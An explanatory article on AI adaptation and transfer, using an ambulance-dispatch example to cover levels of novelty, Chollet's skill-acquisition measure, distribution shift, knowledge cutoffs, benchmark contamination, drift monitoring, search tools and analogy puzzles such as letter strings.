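# How AI systems adapt to changing, analogous and unfamiliar situations, and why their skills transfer poorly

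## What does it mean for an AI system to adapt, and what are the three levels?

Adaptation in artificial intelligence (AI) is a change in a system's behaviour that suits a new situation and draws on information from that situation. Engineers train most AI systems on past examples, then use them in a world that keeps changing. A system can match human experts on the kind of material it learned from and still do badly when conditions shift, when the same kind of problem appears in an unfamiliar field, or when nobody has stated what the problem is. Researchers study these failures under several headings, including generalisation, robustness and transfer learning, and use these terms inconsistently.

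*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) traces two aims through the history of AI. In 1968, Marvin Minsky defined AI as making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. John McCarthy, as a later author paraphrased him, wanted machines that could do tasks they had never seen and that nobody had prepared them for. Chess programs met Minsky's definition long ago, but they don't meet McCarthy's.

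### Training, data and domains

A city ambulance service might want a program that decides which ambulance to send to each call. It could build the program from several years of records, each giving the time, place and severity of a call, the positions of the free ambulances and the length of the trip. The core of the program is a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training means running the records through the model, comparing its choices with good ones, and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. Once the error is low enough, engineers usually freeze the weights and put the model into service. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, in its chapter *Future of AI*, likens the resulting model to a static database, very good at patterns close to those in its training data but inherently poor at adapting.

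Before training, careful engineers set some records aside as test data. A model that also does well on these has generalised, meaning that it performs well on cases that were not in the training data. But the test records come from the same city and the same years as the training records, so they share a distribution, which is the pattern of how often things happen and which things happen together. Friday nights are busy in both sets, and rain slows the ring road in both. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, point out that the classical theories of machine learning assume this similarity, and that without it there are no guarantees in the general case. A distribution shift is a difference between the statistics of the training data and those of the data the model meets in use.

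A domain is a set of tasks that share subject matter, inputs and rules, such as ambulance dispatch, chess or radiology. A problem class is a set of problems that the same kind of method solves, and it includes problems from different domains. For example, dispatching ambulances, dispatching taxis and dispatching lift engineers belong to the same problem class because each involves sending a limited number of vehicles or workers to jobs that arrive unpredictably.

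### Robustness, transfer and adaptation

Suppose the city closes a bridge. The program is robust if it keeps making good decisions without changing internally, perhaps because it uses live travel times and treats the closed bridge as another slow road. It adapts if it sends ambulances towards the closed bridge for a day, records a run of late arrivals, and then raises its travel-time estimates for every route across the river. The evidence for adaptation is the improvement between the first day and the third.

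Transfer concerns how learning one task affects learning another. If the engineers start a second program from the ambulance program's weights, and it needs two weeks of records where a fresh program needs a year, the earlier training has helped. Earlier training can also hurt, when what the program learned from the old task slows its learning of the new one. Measuring transfer therefore means comparing a learner that has had the earlier training with one that has not, while measuring robustness means comparing the same fixed system before and after the change.

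A program can also look from the outside as if it has adapted when it hasn't. Engineers might notice the late arrivals, collect fresh records, retrain the model and release a new version. The ambulance service has then adapted, but the program has not, because people did the noticing and the learning.

Published work mixes up robustness and adaptation. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a person and an AI system both learn face recognition in Japan and then recognise faces correctly in the United States, the Netherlands or Kenya, and counts this as successful adaptation for both. But if the AI system learned nothing from the new faces, it was robust and did not adapt. Chollet also mixes them up. He gives "robustness" as another name for the lowest grade of generalisation, then describes that grade as "adaptation to known unknowns",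 with a cat-and-dog image classifier as his example. Readers therefore need to check claims that a system "adapts well" against what the system did.

*A General Theory of Intelligence*, an online book, suggests checking whether a system adapts by plotting its problem-solving ability against time. An "instinctive" system, whose abilities come entirely from its design, produces a horizontal line at some height, while an adaptive system produces a slope. A single measurement can't distinguish the two, because designers can build into a computer from the start what a person would have to learn. The book considers instinctive systems better in some cases, because they are more stable and efficient when the environment never changes or changes predictably, and because an adaptive system tries to adapt but may not succeed.

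A model with frozen weights can still count as adaptive, although the textbook's picture of a static database suggests otherwise. Many current models do in-context learning, which means they use examples or instructions in their input to do a task while their weights stay the same. If the dispatch program's input includes a log of the last hundred trips, the same call can get a different ambulance on Tuesday than it got on Monday because of what happened in between. That meets the definition of adaptation, which is about behaviour and where the change came from. How long such a change lasts and how far it can reach are separate questions.

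### Three levels of novelty

A situation can depart from the training data by a little or a lot, and the ambulance program shows three regions along the way.

At level one, the domain stays the same but its conditions change. The city opens a hospital and makes a main street one-way, and the population of a suburb ages. Calls now come from different places, and the best ambulance for a given call may also change. The inputs mean the same thing, the permitted actions are the same, and a good outcome is still a fast arrival for the patients who need it most. Only the program's estimates of how often things happen and how long they take are out of date.

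At level two, the program must dispatch crews who repair power lines. The problem has much the same structure as ambulance dispatch, though almost none of the surface details match. Vans correspond to ambulances, faults to calls, and the number of homes without power to severity. The program, or someone working on its behalf, has to find this correspondence and then find where it fails. An ambulance crew hands over its patient within the hour, while a repair may take all day and tie up the van. Most ambulances can take most calls, but a crew without the right certificate cannot work on a high-voltage line. A broken street lamp, unlike many patients, does not get worse while it waits. A system that carries over too much will treat the street lamp as an emergency, and one that carries over too little will have to learn dispatching from scratch.

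At level three, the engineers connect the program to an operation without telling it the rules or what counts as doing well. It has only a few controls and a display of moving coloured marks. The program has to try the controls to find out what they do, work out which results matter, form a plan, and drop that plan if new evidence contradicts it. Its past experience may mislead it. The marks could represent vehicles or stock levels, and a program that has only done dispatch work may spend a long time treating stock levels as vehicles to dispatch.

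The three levels are regions of a continuum, and some cases fall on the borders. For example, moving the ambulance program to a second city, with different street names and hospitals, falls between a change of conditions and a change of trade. *Essentials of general intelligence*, an essay in the Kurzweil Library, described adaptivity as a spectrum from rigid and narrowly domain-specific to flexible and general-purpose. *Generalization in neural networks* (Rohlfs, 2022) makes finer distinctions, surveying generalisation across samples, distributions, domains, tasks, modalities and scopes.

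The level depends as much on what the learner has already seen as on the task. Dispatching repair crews is a level-two problem for a program that has seen only one city's ambulances, but it may be level one, or not new at all, for a model whose training data included records from a thousand dispatch operations, some of them at power companies. The level is hard to determine for models trained on very large collections of text, because outsiders often cannot tell what a collection contained.

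### How other schemes divide the scale

Chollet's scale has three levels above "absence of generalization", which describes programs that face no uncertainty, such as one that plays noughts and crosses by running through every possible game. Local generalisation is the ability to handle new cases from a known distribution, for one task or a well-defined set of tasks, given a dense sample of examples. Broad generalisation is the ability to handle a wide category of related tasks and environments without further human help, including situations the system's creators could not have foreseen. His examples are a fully self-driving car and a robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met before.

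*Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence* (Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues, 2021) builds on Chollet and puts numbers to the levels. A system turns a written request into a small program, and the paper measures how far the required program is from the programs in the training data. Level 0 involves no uncertainty. Level 1 covers requests like "Buy X stock every Y hours" with new values for X and Y, at a distance of up to about 0.15. At level 2, from 0.4 to 0.7, the system has to combine familiar parts. For example, it has seen one program that searches the web and another that saves a list to a file, and must now search and save the results. Level 3 begins at about 0.85, where a system that has only handled web pages might have to learn to drive a car. The ranges have gaps between them, which fits the paper's description of the levels as approximate divisions of a continuous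 spectrum.

Ilievski and colleagues distinguish three kinds of process, and credit the distinction to French. Abstraction turns concrete cases into a general schema, extension applies an existing schema to further situations, and analogy transforms a schema to fit a new context. They link extension to methods such as few-shot learning (learning from a handful of examples) and continual learning (learning over a long series of tasks), and analogy to transfer learning.

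| Ambulance example | Chollet | Venkatasubramanian and colleagues | Ilievski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level one: roads and demand change | Local if the training data covered such changes, broad if nobody foresaw them | Level 1 for new values of familiar variables, level 2 for new combinations | Mostly extension |
| Level two: repair crews | Between broad and extreme | No clear counterpart | Analogy |
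| Level three: rules and goal unstated | Extreme | Level 3, except that the request states the goal | Abstraction from new evidence, probably with the other two |

The three levels match these earlier schemes closely at level three and only loosely elsewhere. Chollet counts his car's ability as broad even though the car stays in one domain, because streets keep producing situations that nobody planned for. On the ambulance scale, that is the hardest form of level one. Repair crews fall between his grades, because dispatching vans is a related task if judged by its method but an entirely different one if judged by its inputs. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues' level 2 is about composition within known domains, which is a different skill from seeing that one domain mirrors another. The categories of Ilievski and colleagues are not degrees of difficulty. For example, the ambulance program used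 abstraction on its first records, and level three also requires abstraction, but with far less evidence and no teacher.

Level three differs from the others mainly because the system is given no goal. In the driving example, someone has asked the system to drive. Chollet's formal model allows for a missing goal, since the feedback on a response can carry partial information or none, but he does not make this a separate grade.

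### Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill

In addition to these levels, Chollet defined the intelligence of a system as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", relative to priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. Priors are what the system brings to a task before seeing any of its data. Experience is the relevant, new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how much the behaviour needed after training differs from the behaviour that was enough during training.

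To make these exact he borrowed a measure from computer science, algorithmic complexity. The complexity H(s) of an object s is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and H(s | t) is the length of the shortest program that produces s when it has t to start from. Let S be the shortest program that does the task well enough in the final evaluation, and T the shortest program that does perfectly on the training situations. Then

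generalisation difficulty = H(S | T) / H(S)

The result lies between 0 and 1. Chollet's formula gives the share of S that T leaves unexplained, although his prose describes it as the share that T explains, which wouldn't make sense as a difficulty. He defines the difficulty of moving from one task to another in the same way, with the first task's solution in place of T. Suppose, with invented figures, that a good program for dispatching repair crews takes 1,000 bits to write down, and that 400 of them are still missing when one starts from a good ambulance dispatch program. The difficulty is then 0.4. It might be 0.05 for adapting the ambulance program to a bridge closure, and 0.95 for a situation at level three.

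The shortest rule that fits the past can be a poor guide to the future. Chollet gives a small example in which a learner sees two labelled points on a line, −0.75 marked false and 0.15 marked true. One of the shortest rules that fit them is "true if above zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right. A learner that keeps only what the training situations required discards information it would need to handle surprises, so being ready for them takes more space.

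For each task, the contribution to the intelligence score is in outline

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Chollet's full formula weights this ratio by the value placed on the task, averages it over the possible courses of training, and then averages over all tasks in the scope. Its measure of difficulty also accounts for what the system contained at the start. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at dispatching repair crews, both with a difficulty of 0.4 and priors of 0.3. One gets there with experience of 0.3, while the other needs everything repeated and takes 0.9. An ordinary test of skill would score them equally, but the ratio is about 0.67 for the quick learner and 0.33 for the slow one.

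Chollet states several of the definition's limits himself. He does not claim that it is the one true definition. The scope and the values are subjective choices, and he argues for basing them on human tasks. This touches on a dispute about how general people are. He stresses how specialised they look against the space of all possible problems, while *If Anyone Builds It*, on its page *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, stresses how much more general they are than a chess machine. The formula also leaves out computation, time, energy and risk, which he lists as possible additions, so a system that learned from five examples would score very well even if it used a power station's output for a week.

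A bigger practical problem is that nobody can compute the quantities, because no procedure finds the shortest program in every case. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues proposed their own index, the g-index, largely for this reason. Their results show that a more skilled model can be less efficient. They trained several language models of the period on the same kind of request, and the smallest, a version of GPT-2 with 345 million weights, got the best index score with a performance of 0.697. A version more than four times as large performed slightly better, at 0.708, but it used twice as many examples and nearly fifty times the computation, and its index score was lower. This ranking depends on a formula whose constants came from trends the team saw while experimenting, and which treats every model's priors as the same fixed number. The average distance between training and test tasks was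 also just 0.09, so the experiments tested only level 1.

### New to the system, or new to its developers?

"New" can mean new to the program or new to both the program and its engineers, and what a test result shows depends on which is meant. Suppose the ambulance engineers know that a stadium will open in spring and write a rule for match days. The program then handles the first match well. It coped with something new on what Chollet calls the system-centric view, because it had never encountered a match day. It did not on his developer-aware view, because the engineers had anticipated match days and written the rule. A flood that the program had never encountered and its engineers had not anticipated would be new on both views.

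Chollet argues that ordinary measures of generalisation consider only whether a situation is new to the system, not whether its developers anticipated it, and so credit the system with their foresight. His example is ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Its programmer could study the puzzles, work out their abstract form and write the solution as code. The program's results therefore revealed something about the programmer, even though the same puzzles would have been informative about a person who solved them.

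Built-in knowledge and data are the two ways to "buy" a score, in Chollet's phrase. A program relying on data could consist of a huge table of situations, each with the right response, and a rule that looks up the nearest match. It would generalise only to situations close to those in the table, and more data would not change how far it could generalise from any one entry. Yet with unlimited examples it could master any video game, since every situation would have a near neighbour in the table. An ambulance program trained on a perfect simulator of its city could score very well in the same way, then fail when something happened in the real city that had never happened in the simulator.

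Chollet's real-world example was OpenAI Five, a system that played the team video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players well below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably. From cases like this, Chollet concluded in 2019 that the deep learning systems of the time were local generalisers, in effect very large lookup tables. He left open that later systems might do better, but he would not accept another high score on a task known in advance as proof.

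If a city wants its ambulances dispatched well and conditions there don't change, skill at the task is the right measure, as Chollet grants, and it hardly matters whether that skill came from engineers, data or a more sophisticated method. But people can't use a high score to predict what the system will do after a flood changes those conditions.

For a test to support that kind of prediction, Chollet requires that it use tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen, hold the amount of training experience fixed so that extra practice cannot raise the score, and list the prior knowledge it assumes. He designed the puzzles of his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, the first of the ARC-AGI tests, to meet these requirements. A task can be kept secret from developers, but when a model has been trained on much of the public internet, it is harder to be sure that the data contained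 nothing similar, since even the developers may not know.

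## What happens when a familiar domain changes?

At level one, the ambulance program keeps its task and its inputs while the city around it changes. How much this hurts depends on which part of the data has changed. Suppose the service also uses a demand forecast, a model that predicts whether a coming shift will need an extra crew. Let x be everything the forecast receives about a shift, such as the date, the hours and the weather, and let y be the right answer. The training records follow a joint distribution P(x,y), the probability of meeting a particular x together with a particular y. It splits into two factors:

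P(x,y) = P(x) P(y|x)

P(x) is how often each kind of shift comes up, and P(y|x) is how likely each answer is for a given kind of shift.

### Covariate shift, concept shift and label shift

In a covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. Suppose the forecast is right on 95% of day shifts and 60% of night shifts, perhaps because the engineers had few night records. When 90% of shifts are day shifts, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. If the service then starts running as many night shifts as day shifts, accuracy falls to 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%. What the forecast learned is still true, and its accuracy on each kind of shift is unchanged. Overall accuracy falls because more of the shifts are now night shifts, which it has always predicted less accurately.

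In a concept shift, P(y|x) changes. Suppose the city opens a walk-in clinic near its bars, and people with minor injuries stop calling ambulances. A Friday night in June produces the same input as last year but no longer needs an extra crew, so part of what the forecasting model learned is now false.

Label shift is easier to see with the factors the other way round, as P(x,y) = P(y) P(x|y). How common each answer is, P(y), changes, but the signs each answer produces, P(x|y), stay the same. Suppose 5% of emergency calls are for heart attacks, and 60% of heart attack callers mention breathlessness but only 10% of other callers do. A call that mentions breathlessness is then for a heart attack with probability 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.095), or 24%. If a cold winter doubles the share of heart attacks to 10%, that probability rises to 40%. P(y|x) has therefore changed too, but engineers can work out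 the correction from the new share of heart attacks without collecting new labelled calls.

Real changes usually mix these types, and the type can depend on what the model receives. A heatwave is a covariate shift for a forecasting model that receives the temperature, but a concept shift for one that doesn't, because the same input, such as a Tuesday in July, now corresponds to a busier day. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), missing variables like this make concept shift common in tables of records, while covariate shift dominates in image recognition, where people label different images consistently.

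### Re-weighting the old records

Engineers can sometimes correct for a covariate shift with the records they already have. If e(x) is the model's error rate on inputs of kind x, its average error in use is

Σ P_use(x) e(x) = Σ P_train(x) w(x) e(x), where w(x) = P_use(x) / P_train(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the old records, with each one counted w(x) times, a method called importance weighting. In the example, a day record gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, and a night record gets 0.5 / 0.1, or 5. With these weights, the old test records give an accuracy of 77.5%, so the engineers can predict the fall if they know the new mix. If they retrain with the same weights, a mistake on a night record counts nine times as much as one on a day record, and the model loses some accuracy on days but gains accuracy on nights.

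The method needs old records of every kind that will come up, because weighting can't make up for having no night records. Large weights also make the result noisy. By a standard approximation, 1,000 records weighted as above carry about as much information as 360 unweighted ones.

Importance weighting can't correct for a concept shift, because the weights depend only on the input x. They change how much each old record counts, but not its answer. After the clinic opens, every old record of a Friday night in June still has "extra crew" as its answer, and giving those records more weight makes the model fit that outdated answer more closely.

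Weighting is also less useful for large neural networks than the formula suggests. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found a clear effect early in training that faded as training went on. For most of the weight ratios they tried, from 256:1 to 1:256, the final network was indistinguishable from one trained without weighting. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, worked out the mathematics behind this. Roughly, a network big enough to get every training record right has no training mistakes left, so how heavily each mistake is weighted hardly matters. Byrd and Lipton found that penalizing large network weights restored some of the effect, but the result then depended on the size of the penalty.

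### How much accuracy models lost over time

Much of the earlier research on distribution shift used artificial changes, such as recoloured digits or noisy photographs. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice, including tumour slides from a new hospital and wildlife photographs from a new camera. It treats all data as a mixture, P = Σ q_d P_d, where P_d is the distribution of data from source d, such as a hospital or region, and q_d is that source's share. Sometimes only the shares change, as with the day and night shifts, and sometimes the test data come from sources absent from training. A model classifying land use from satellite images was right on 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa, a difference that a single average would hide.

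In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) studied only changes over time. They trained models on records from earlier years, then tested them on unused records from those years and on later records.

| Task | Same years (%) | Later years (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender from school yearbook photographs | 98.0 | 79.5 |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 |
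| Death in hospital* | 90.9 | 72.9 |
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| Research field from a paper's title | 53.8 | 45.9 |

*For this task, the score is the chance that the model ranks a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived. The other scores are accuracies.

The losses range from 4 points to more than 18, and they don't always grow with time. The yearbook models, trained on photographs from before 1970, did better on photographs from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s. Yao and colleagues tried 13 training methods, and none was consistently better than ordinary training. One that aligns a model's internal features across periods raised the score for predicting hospital deaths from 72.9 to 78.0, but it lowered accuracy in classifying land use from 54.1% to 49.4%.

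Neither benchmark shows how much a typical model's performance declines, because both teams chose datasets on which performance dropped. Koh and colleagues list several datasets they left out because the shift barely reduced performance, including one on object recognition for driving in different places.

### Facts and software that change after training

A language model's training data end at a date called its cutoff. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) represents a fact about who holds a position as a function of time, which is constant during each holder's tenure and changes when the next holder takes over. This is concept shift, because the correct answer to the same question changes over time. A model with frozen weights tends to return whoever held the position at its cutoff.

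It can be hard to determine when a model's knowledge ends. The benchmark *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates this date by asking 1,713 questions about news events from the past five years and finding where accuracy changes abruptly. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) compares such measurements with the cutoffs vendors state. For OpenAI's GPT-5, both were the third quarter of 2024. For Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, ten quarters before the stated cutoff.

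A model can also give an outdated answer even when its training data contained the new one. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark built on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, cites an experiment with four openly available models. In 4.1–10.3% of the changes of officeholder examined, the model scored the former officeholder above the new one, although it could still produce the new name. Adding a one-line date before the question corrected 61–81% of these cases. So some answers that seem to show outdated knowledge occur because the model picks the wrong period, and stating the date in the input can correct them.

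Software libraries, collections of ready-made functions that programmers build on, change in a similar way. New versions rename functions, alter their parameters or remove them. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 29 versions of three popular Python libraries, without tools or extended reasoning. GPT-5.5 scored 92.3 on functions that stayed the same across versions and 86.1 on those that changed, while the largest Qwen3.5 model scored 80.2 and 68.9. The gap was widest for the newest versions, and how close a version was to the training cutoff did not explain it.

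Cipollone and colleagues blame the way training blends code from many versions into one set of weights. Stating the required version in the prompt did not improve accuracy, but describing what the missing function does without naming it added 10–20 points. Extended reasoning raised the scores of the three models they retested, but the gap still widened at the same rate. The gap did narrow across successive models in at least the GPT family.

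### Separating skill from recall

Correct solutions to coding and mathematics problems don't go out of date as facts can. So if a model does worse on problems published after its training cutoff, outdated knowledge is probably not the reason. A more likely reason is test contamination, meaning that the older problems, or close copies of them, were in the training data and the model recalled some of the answers.

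*Perish or Flourish?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o solved 52.0% of Java problems published before its training cutoff, but only 32.8% of those published after it. Suppose the two sets were equally hard, and the model did better on the older problems only because it recalled some published answers. It would then have solved 32.8% of the older problems by skill and recalled the answers to another 19.2%, which is about 29% of those it couldn't solve by skill. In Haskell and OCaml, two languages that are rare in training data, its scores were low on older problems and did not fall on newer ones.

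The assumption that older and newer problems are equally hard may be wrong, since problem setters may have made later problems harder. One check is to alter the problems so that a memorised answer no longer fits. *AlgoBench* (2026) reports that GPT-4o solved 82.4% of original problems from 2020 and 63.8% of those from 2024, a fall of 18.6 points. The gap between its scores on the original and altered versions shrank from 38.2 to 23.1 points, so it solved 44.2% of the altered 2020 problems and 40.7% of the altered 2024 ones. That is a fall of only 3.5 points, so harder problems explain little of the drop on the originals unless the alterations hid the difference in difficulty. Recall can't explain all of the remaining 23.1-point gap, because GPT-4o's training data end in 2023, so the alterations must also have made the problems harder.

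Another check is to test two models with different training cutoffs on the same problems. If the problems became harder in a certain month, both models should do worse on problems published from that month on. If the models did better on older problems because they recalled them from training, each model's scores should drop on problems published after its own cutoff.

A model whose scores don't drop after its training cutoff may still be contaminated. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 multi-step questions from mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months. Eight models, in pairs with different cutoffs, scored an average of 2.19 points higher on questions from after their cutoffs. But when the team asked models to fill in words blanked out of the abstracts of some of the same papers, most did worse after the cutoff, though often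 by only a point or two. The team also had a model reword LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark known for a clear drop in scores at the cutoff. The clear drop disappeared, even though the same solutions still worked.

To see why, Zhang and colleagues used a model with public training data and 40 papers that were certainly in that data. They estimated which training documents had most influenced each answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the rewritten ones. The rewriting had apparently hidden the link to the memorised text. They also concede that papers published after the cutoff may have contained easier results, which would raise scores and hide a fall.

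The method is also running out of test material. *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of AI-generated code (2026), found stated cutoffs as late as June 2026, which leaves only months of newer problems for testing the latest models. It found no stated cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai or Moonshot. Some developers also use newer data in the later stages of training than in the first. The review cites more direct evidence of recall on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real bug reports. Given only the bug report, models named the faulty file up to 76% of the time, compared with at most 53% for other projects.

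### How a deployed system can detect a change

The most reliable way to detect a change is to compare predictions with outcomes. The ambulance service knows by morning whether a night shift needed its extra crew, so it can track accuracy week by week. But *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) points out that in healthcare, the right answers may be expensive or need a person to supply them.

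When outcomes aren't available, engineers can compare new inputs with the training inputs. Two popular tools for this, according to *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), are the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and the Population Stability Index. The test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The index divides the inputs into groups, with shares p in training and q in use, and adds up (q − p) ln(q / p) over the groups. It is 0 when the shares haven't changed. When two groups go from 90% and 10% of the inputs to 50% each, it is 0.88, and an alarm would be justified.

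But changes in the inputs don't reliably show whether accuracy has fallen. If the service cut its night shifts to 1% of the total, the index would be 0.22, high enough to trigger many alarms, but accuracy would rise to 94.65%. After the clinic opened, the index would stay at 0 even though the forecast got worse. A test that uses only the inputs can't detect a concept shift that leaves P(x) unchanged.

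Engineers can reduce the false alarms by training several models that do equally well on the old records and comparing their answers on new inputs. If the models agreed before but now differ, the old records did not contain enough information to determine the answers for the new inputs. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures* presents a version of this method that is mathematically guaranteed to detect harmful shifts, but only under assumptions about how the data have changed.

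A model's confidence is a poor warning of change, for a similar reason. A frozen model computes its confidence from its input and its weights. If the forecast gave "extra crew" a probability of 95% for a certain Friday before the clinic opened, it will give the same 95% for an identical Friday afterwards. The figure may have been accurate on the old data, but the calculation doesn't account for the clinic.

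Language models can at least be asked about new things, and some indicate when they don't know about them. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* also reports whether models claimed to know each fact. GPT-5 stopped claiming knowledge at the point where its accuracy fell. Llama-3.3-70B kept claiming knowledge for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance, and two Qwen models claimed to know about 70% of the facts but had accuracies of 36–37%, where guessing would give 27%. The later training that turns a base model, which simply predicts text, into an assistant may partly cause this overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that stated confidence matches accuracy significantly less well in assistant models than in the base models they come from.

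### How far search and documents make up for stale weights

A model with a search tool doesn't need up-to-date weights if it finds the right page and uses it. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC news over two weeks in February 2026. Four of them scored between 90.4% and 95.6%, GPT-5 scored 85.0%, and the older GPT-4o mini scored 69.0%. In a comparison with and without search, accuracy was 89–97% with it and 51–61% without it, so search closed most of the gap to a perfect score. Guessing among the five options would give 20%, so even without search the models could evidently infer a good deal from the wording and from older knowledge.

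The conditions were favourable because search engines index the BBC well. When models answered one day's questions without answer options, their scores were 16–17% lower on average. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi, compared with 89–91% in the other languages, and models answering in Hindi cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. More than 70% of errors came from failing to find the right source. When Suzgun and colleagues added a false detail to the question, accuracy fell to 19–70%.

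A search tool also helps only if the model uses it. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, asked five commercial models about news from November 2025 and about common knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for 90–92% of the news questions and almost none of the others. Their accuracy on the news questions was 83%, up from 37% and 24% without search. Mistral Small searched for only about 20% of the news questions, although it was right 38 of the 39 times it did. It usually chose "not enough information", so it often identified that it lacked information but did not search for it. The comparison is rough, partly because a coding error kept GPT-5 mini from receiving an instruction to search sparingly. Many of the news questions also contained a year or a word like "recent", and without such cues GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast were worse at choosing when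 to search.

Code offers few such cues. Cipollone and colleagues point out that a model can write an older function that still runs in the new version, so no error message prompts a search. Even finding the documentation may not be enough. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a note about each of 270 library changes made after the models' cutoffs. About three quarters of the resulting programs used the change at least in part, and 42.55% of those ran. With the full documentation, 66.36% ran, and prompts that asked the models to reason or check their work added about 11 percentage points. Most of these models were small or several years old, so the figures probably understate how well the best current systems can use documentation.

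Developers can also update a model's weights, but this may erase older knowledge that people still need. *RAG or Learning?* (2026), which compares updating with retrieval, therefore tests models on events from before 2024 as well as events up to October 2025.

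## Do AI systems carry what they know to analogous settings?

At level two, extra documents don't solve the problem. A program built to dispatch ambulances and then used to dispatch repair crews could search everything the power company has written and still not find that a fault corresponds to an emergency call. To find that, it needs an analogy, which is a mapping between two situations that keeps the relations among things while the things themselves change. In this case, a van goes to a fault just as an ambulance goes to a call.

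The psychologist Dedre Gentner made this idea precise in her structure-mapping theory, which Mitchell reviews in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The theory describes a situation by its objects (a planet), their attributes (yellow), the relations between objects (revolves around) and higher-order relations between those relations (causes). A good analogy carries over the relations but few of the attributes.

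The Structure-Mapping Engine, a program built on the theory, pairs up the parts of two such descriptions. To compare the solar system with an atom, it pairs the two "revolves around" relations because they have the same name. The planet then corresponds to the electron because each fills the first place in that relation, and the sun to the nucleus because each fills the second. Each part can have at most one partner. The sun's colour has no counterpart in the atom, so the program leaves it out. If several complete mappings are possible, the program ranks one that keeps a connected system of relations above one that keeps scattered matches.

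Lovett and colleagues used the engine in a larger program that solved 56 of the 60 puzzles in Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which the solver completes a grid of shapes. But people had already divided the images into objects for the program, and Mitchell says the theory should cover this kind of preparation. If engineers describe both dispatch jobs with the relation "goes to", the engine can pair them at once. If they write "treats" for an ambulance and "repairs" for a van, the names no longer match, so finding the analogy depends heavily on how the jobs are described. Mitchell argues that people build the description and the mapping together, and use each to revise the other.

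Language models work from ordinary text, without a hand-made list of objects and relations. *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (2024) points out that if these models can still solve analogies, theories that assume special built-in machinery for analogy need stronger evidence.

### A letter-string analogy, step by step

Much of the evidence comes from letter strings, a kind of puzzle that Douglas Hofstadter devised. Here is a simple one:

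a b c d → a b c e
i j k l → ?

The solver compares the first two strings and sees that only the last letter changes, from d to e. Since e follows d in the alphabet, this suggests the rule "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet". The solver then maps a to i, b to j, c to k and d to l, because the letters in each pair have the same position and both strings run in alphabetical order. Applying the rule to l gives m, so the answer is i j k m.

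The rule "replace the last letter with e" also fits the example, and it gives i j k e. That answer carries over a specific letter, while most people carry over the relation between letters. These puzzles have no single correct answer, but researchers mark the more abstract one as correct.

Hodel and West, in *Response* (2023), replaced the ordinary alphabet with an invented one, which has the same 26 letters in a scrambled order. It begins x y l k w b f z t, and the letters q a h v g m come one after another near the middle. One puzzle in this alphabet is:

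q a h v → q a h m
k w b f → ?

In the new list, the letters q a h v fill places 13 to 16 and m is in place 18, so the last letter has moved two places on, skipping g. The letters k w b f fill places 4 to 7, and t is two places after f, so the answer is k w b t. The mapping works the same way as before, with q matched to k and v to f. But the memorised alphabet is useless here, because in it q a h v are out of order and m comes before v. The solver has to find each letter in the new list and work out how far apart the letters are.

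### The dispute over altered alphabets

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave GPT-3 and 57 students analogy puzzles based on the ordinary alphabet. The puzzles combined six kinds of change, such as extending or sorting a sequence, with complications such as doubled letters, reversed order or numbers in place of letters. GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students', so on puzzles where students were right half the time, it would have been right about 64% of the time. Most of its advantage came from the simplest puzzles. GPT-3 and the students tended to do badly on the same kinds of puzzle, with a correlation of 0.7. GPT-3 also did well on puzzles that moved from letters to words, such as "a b c → a b d; cold cool warm → ?". Webb and colleagues concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged without direct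 training.

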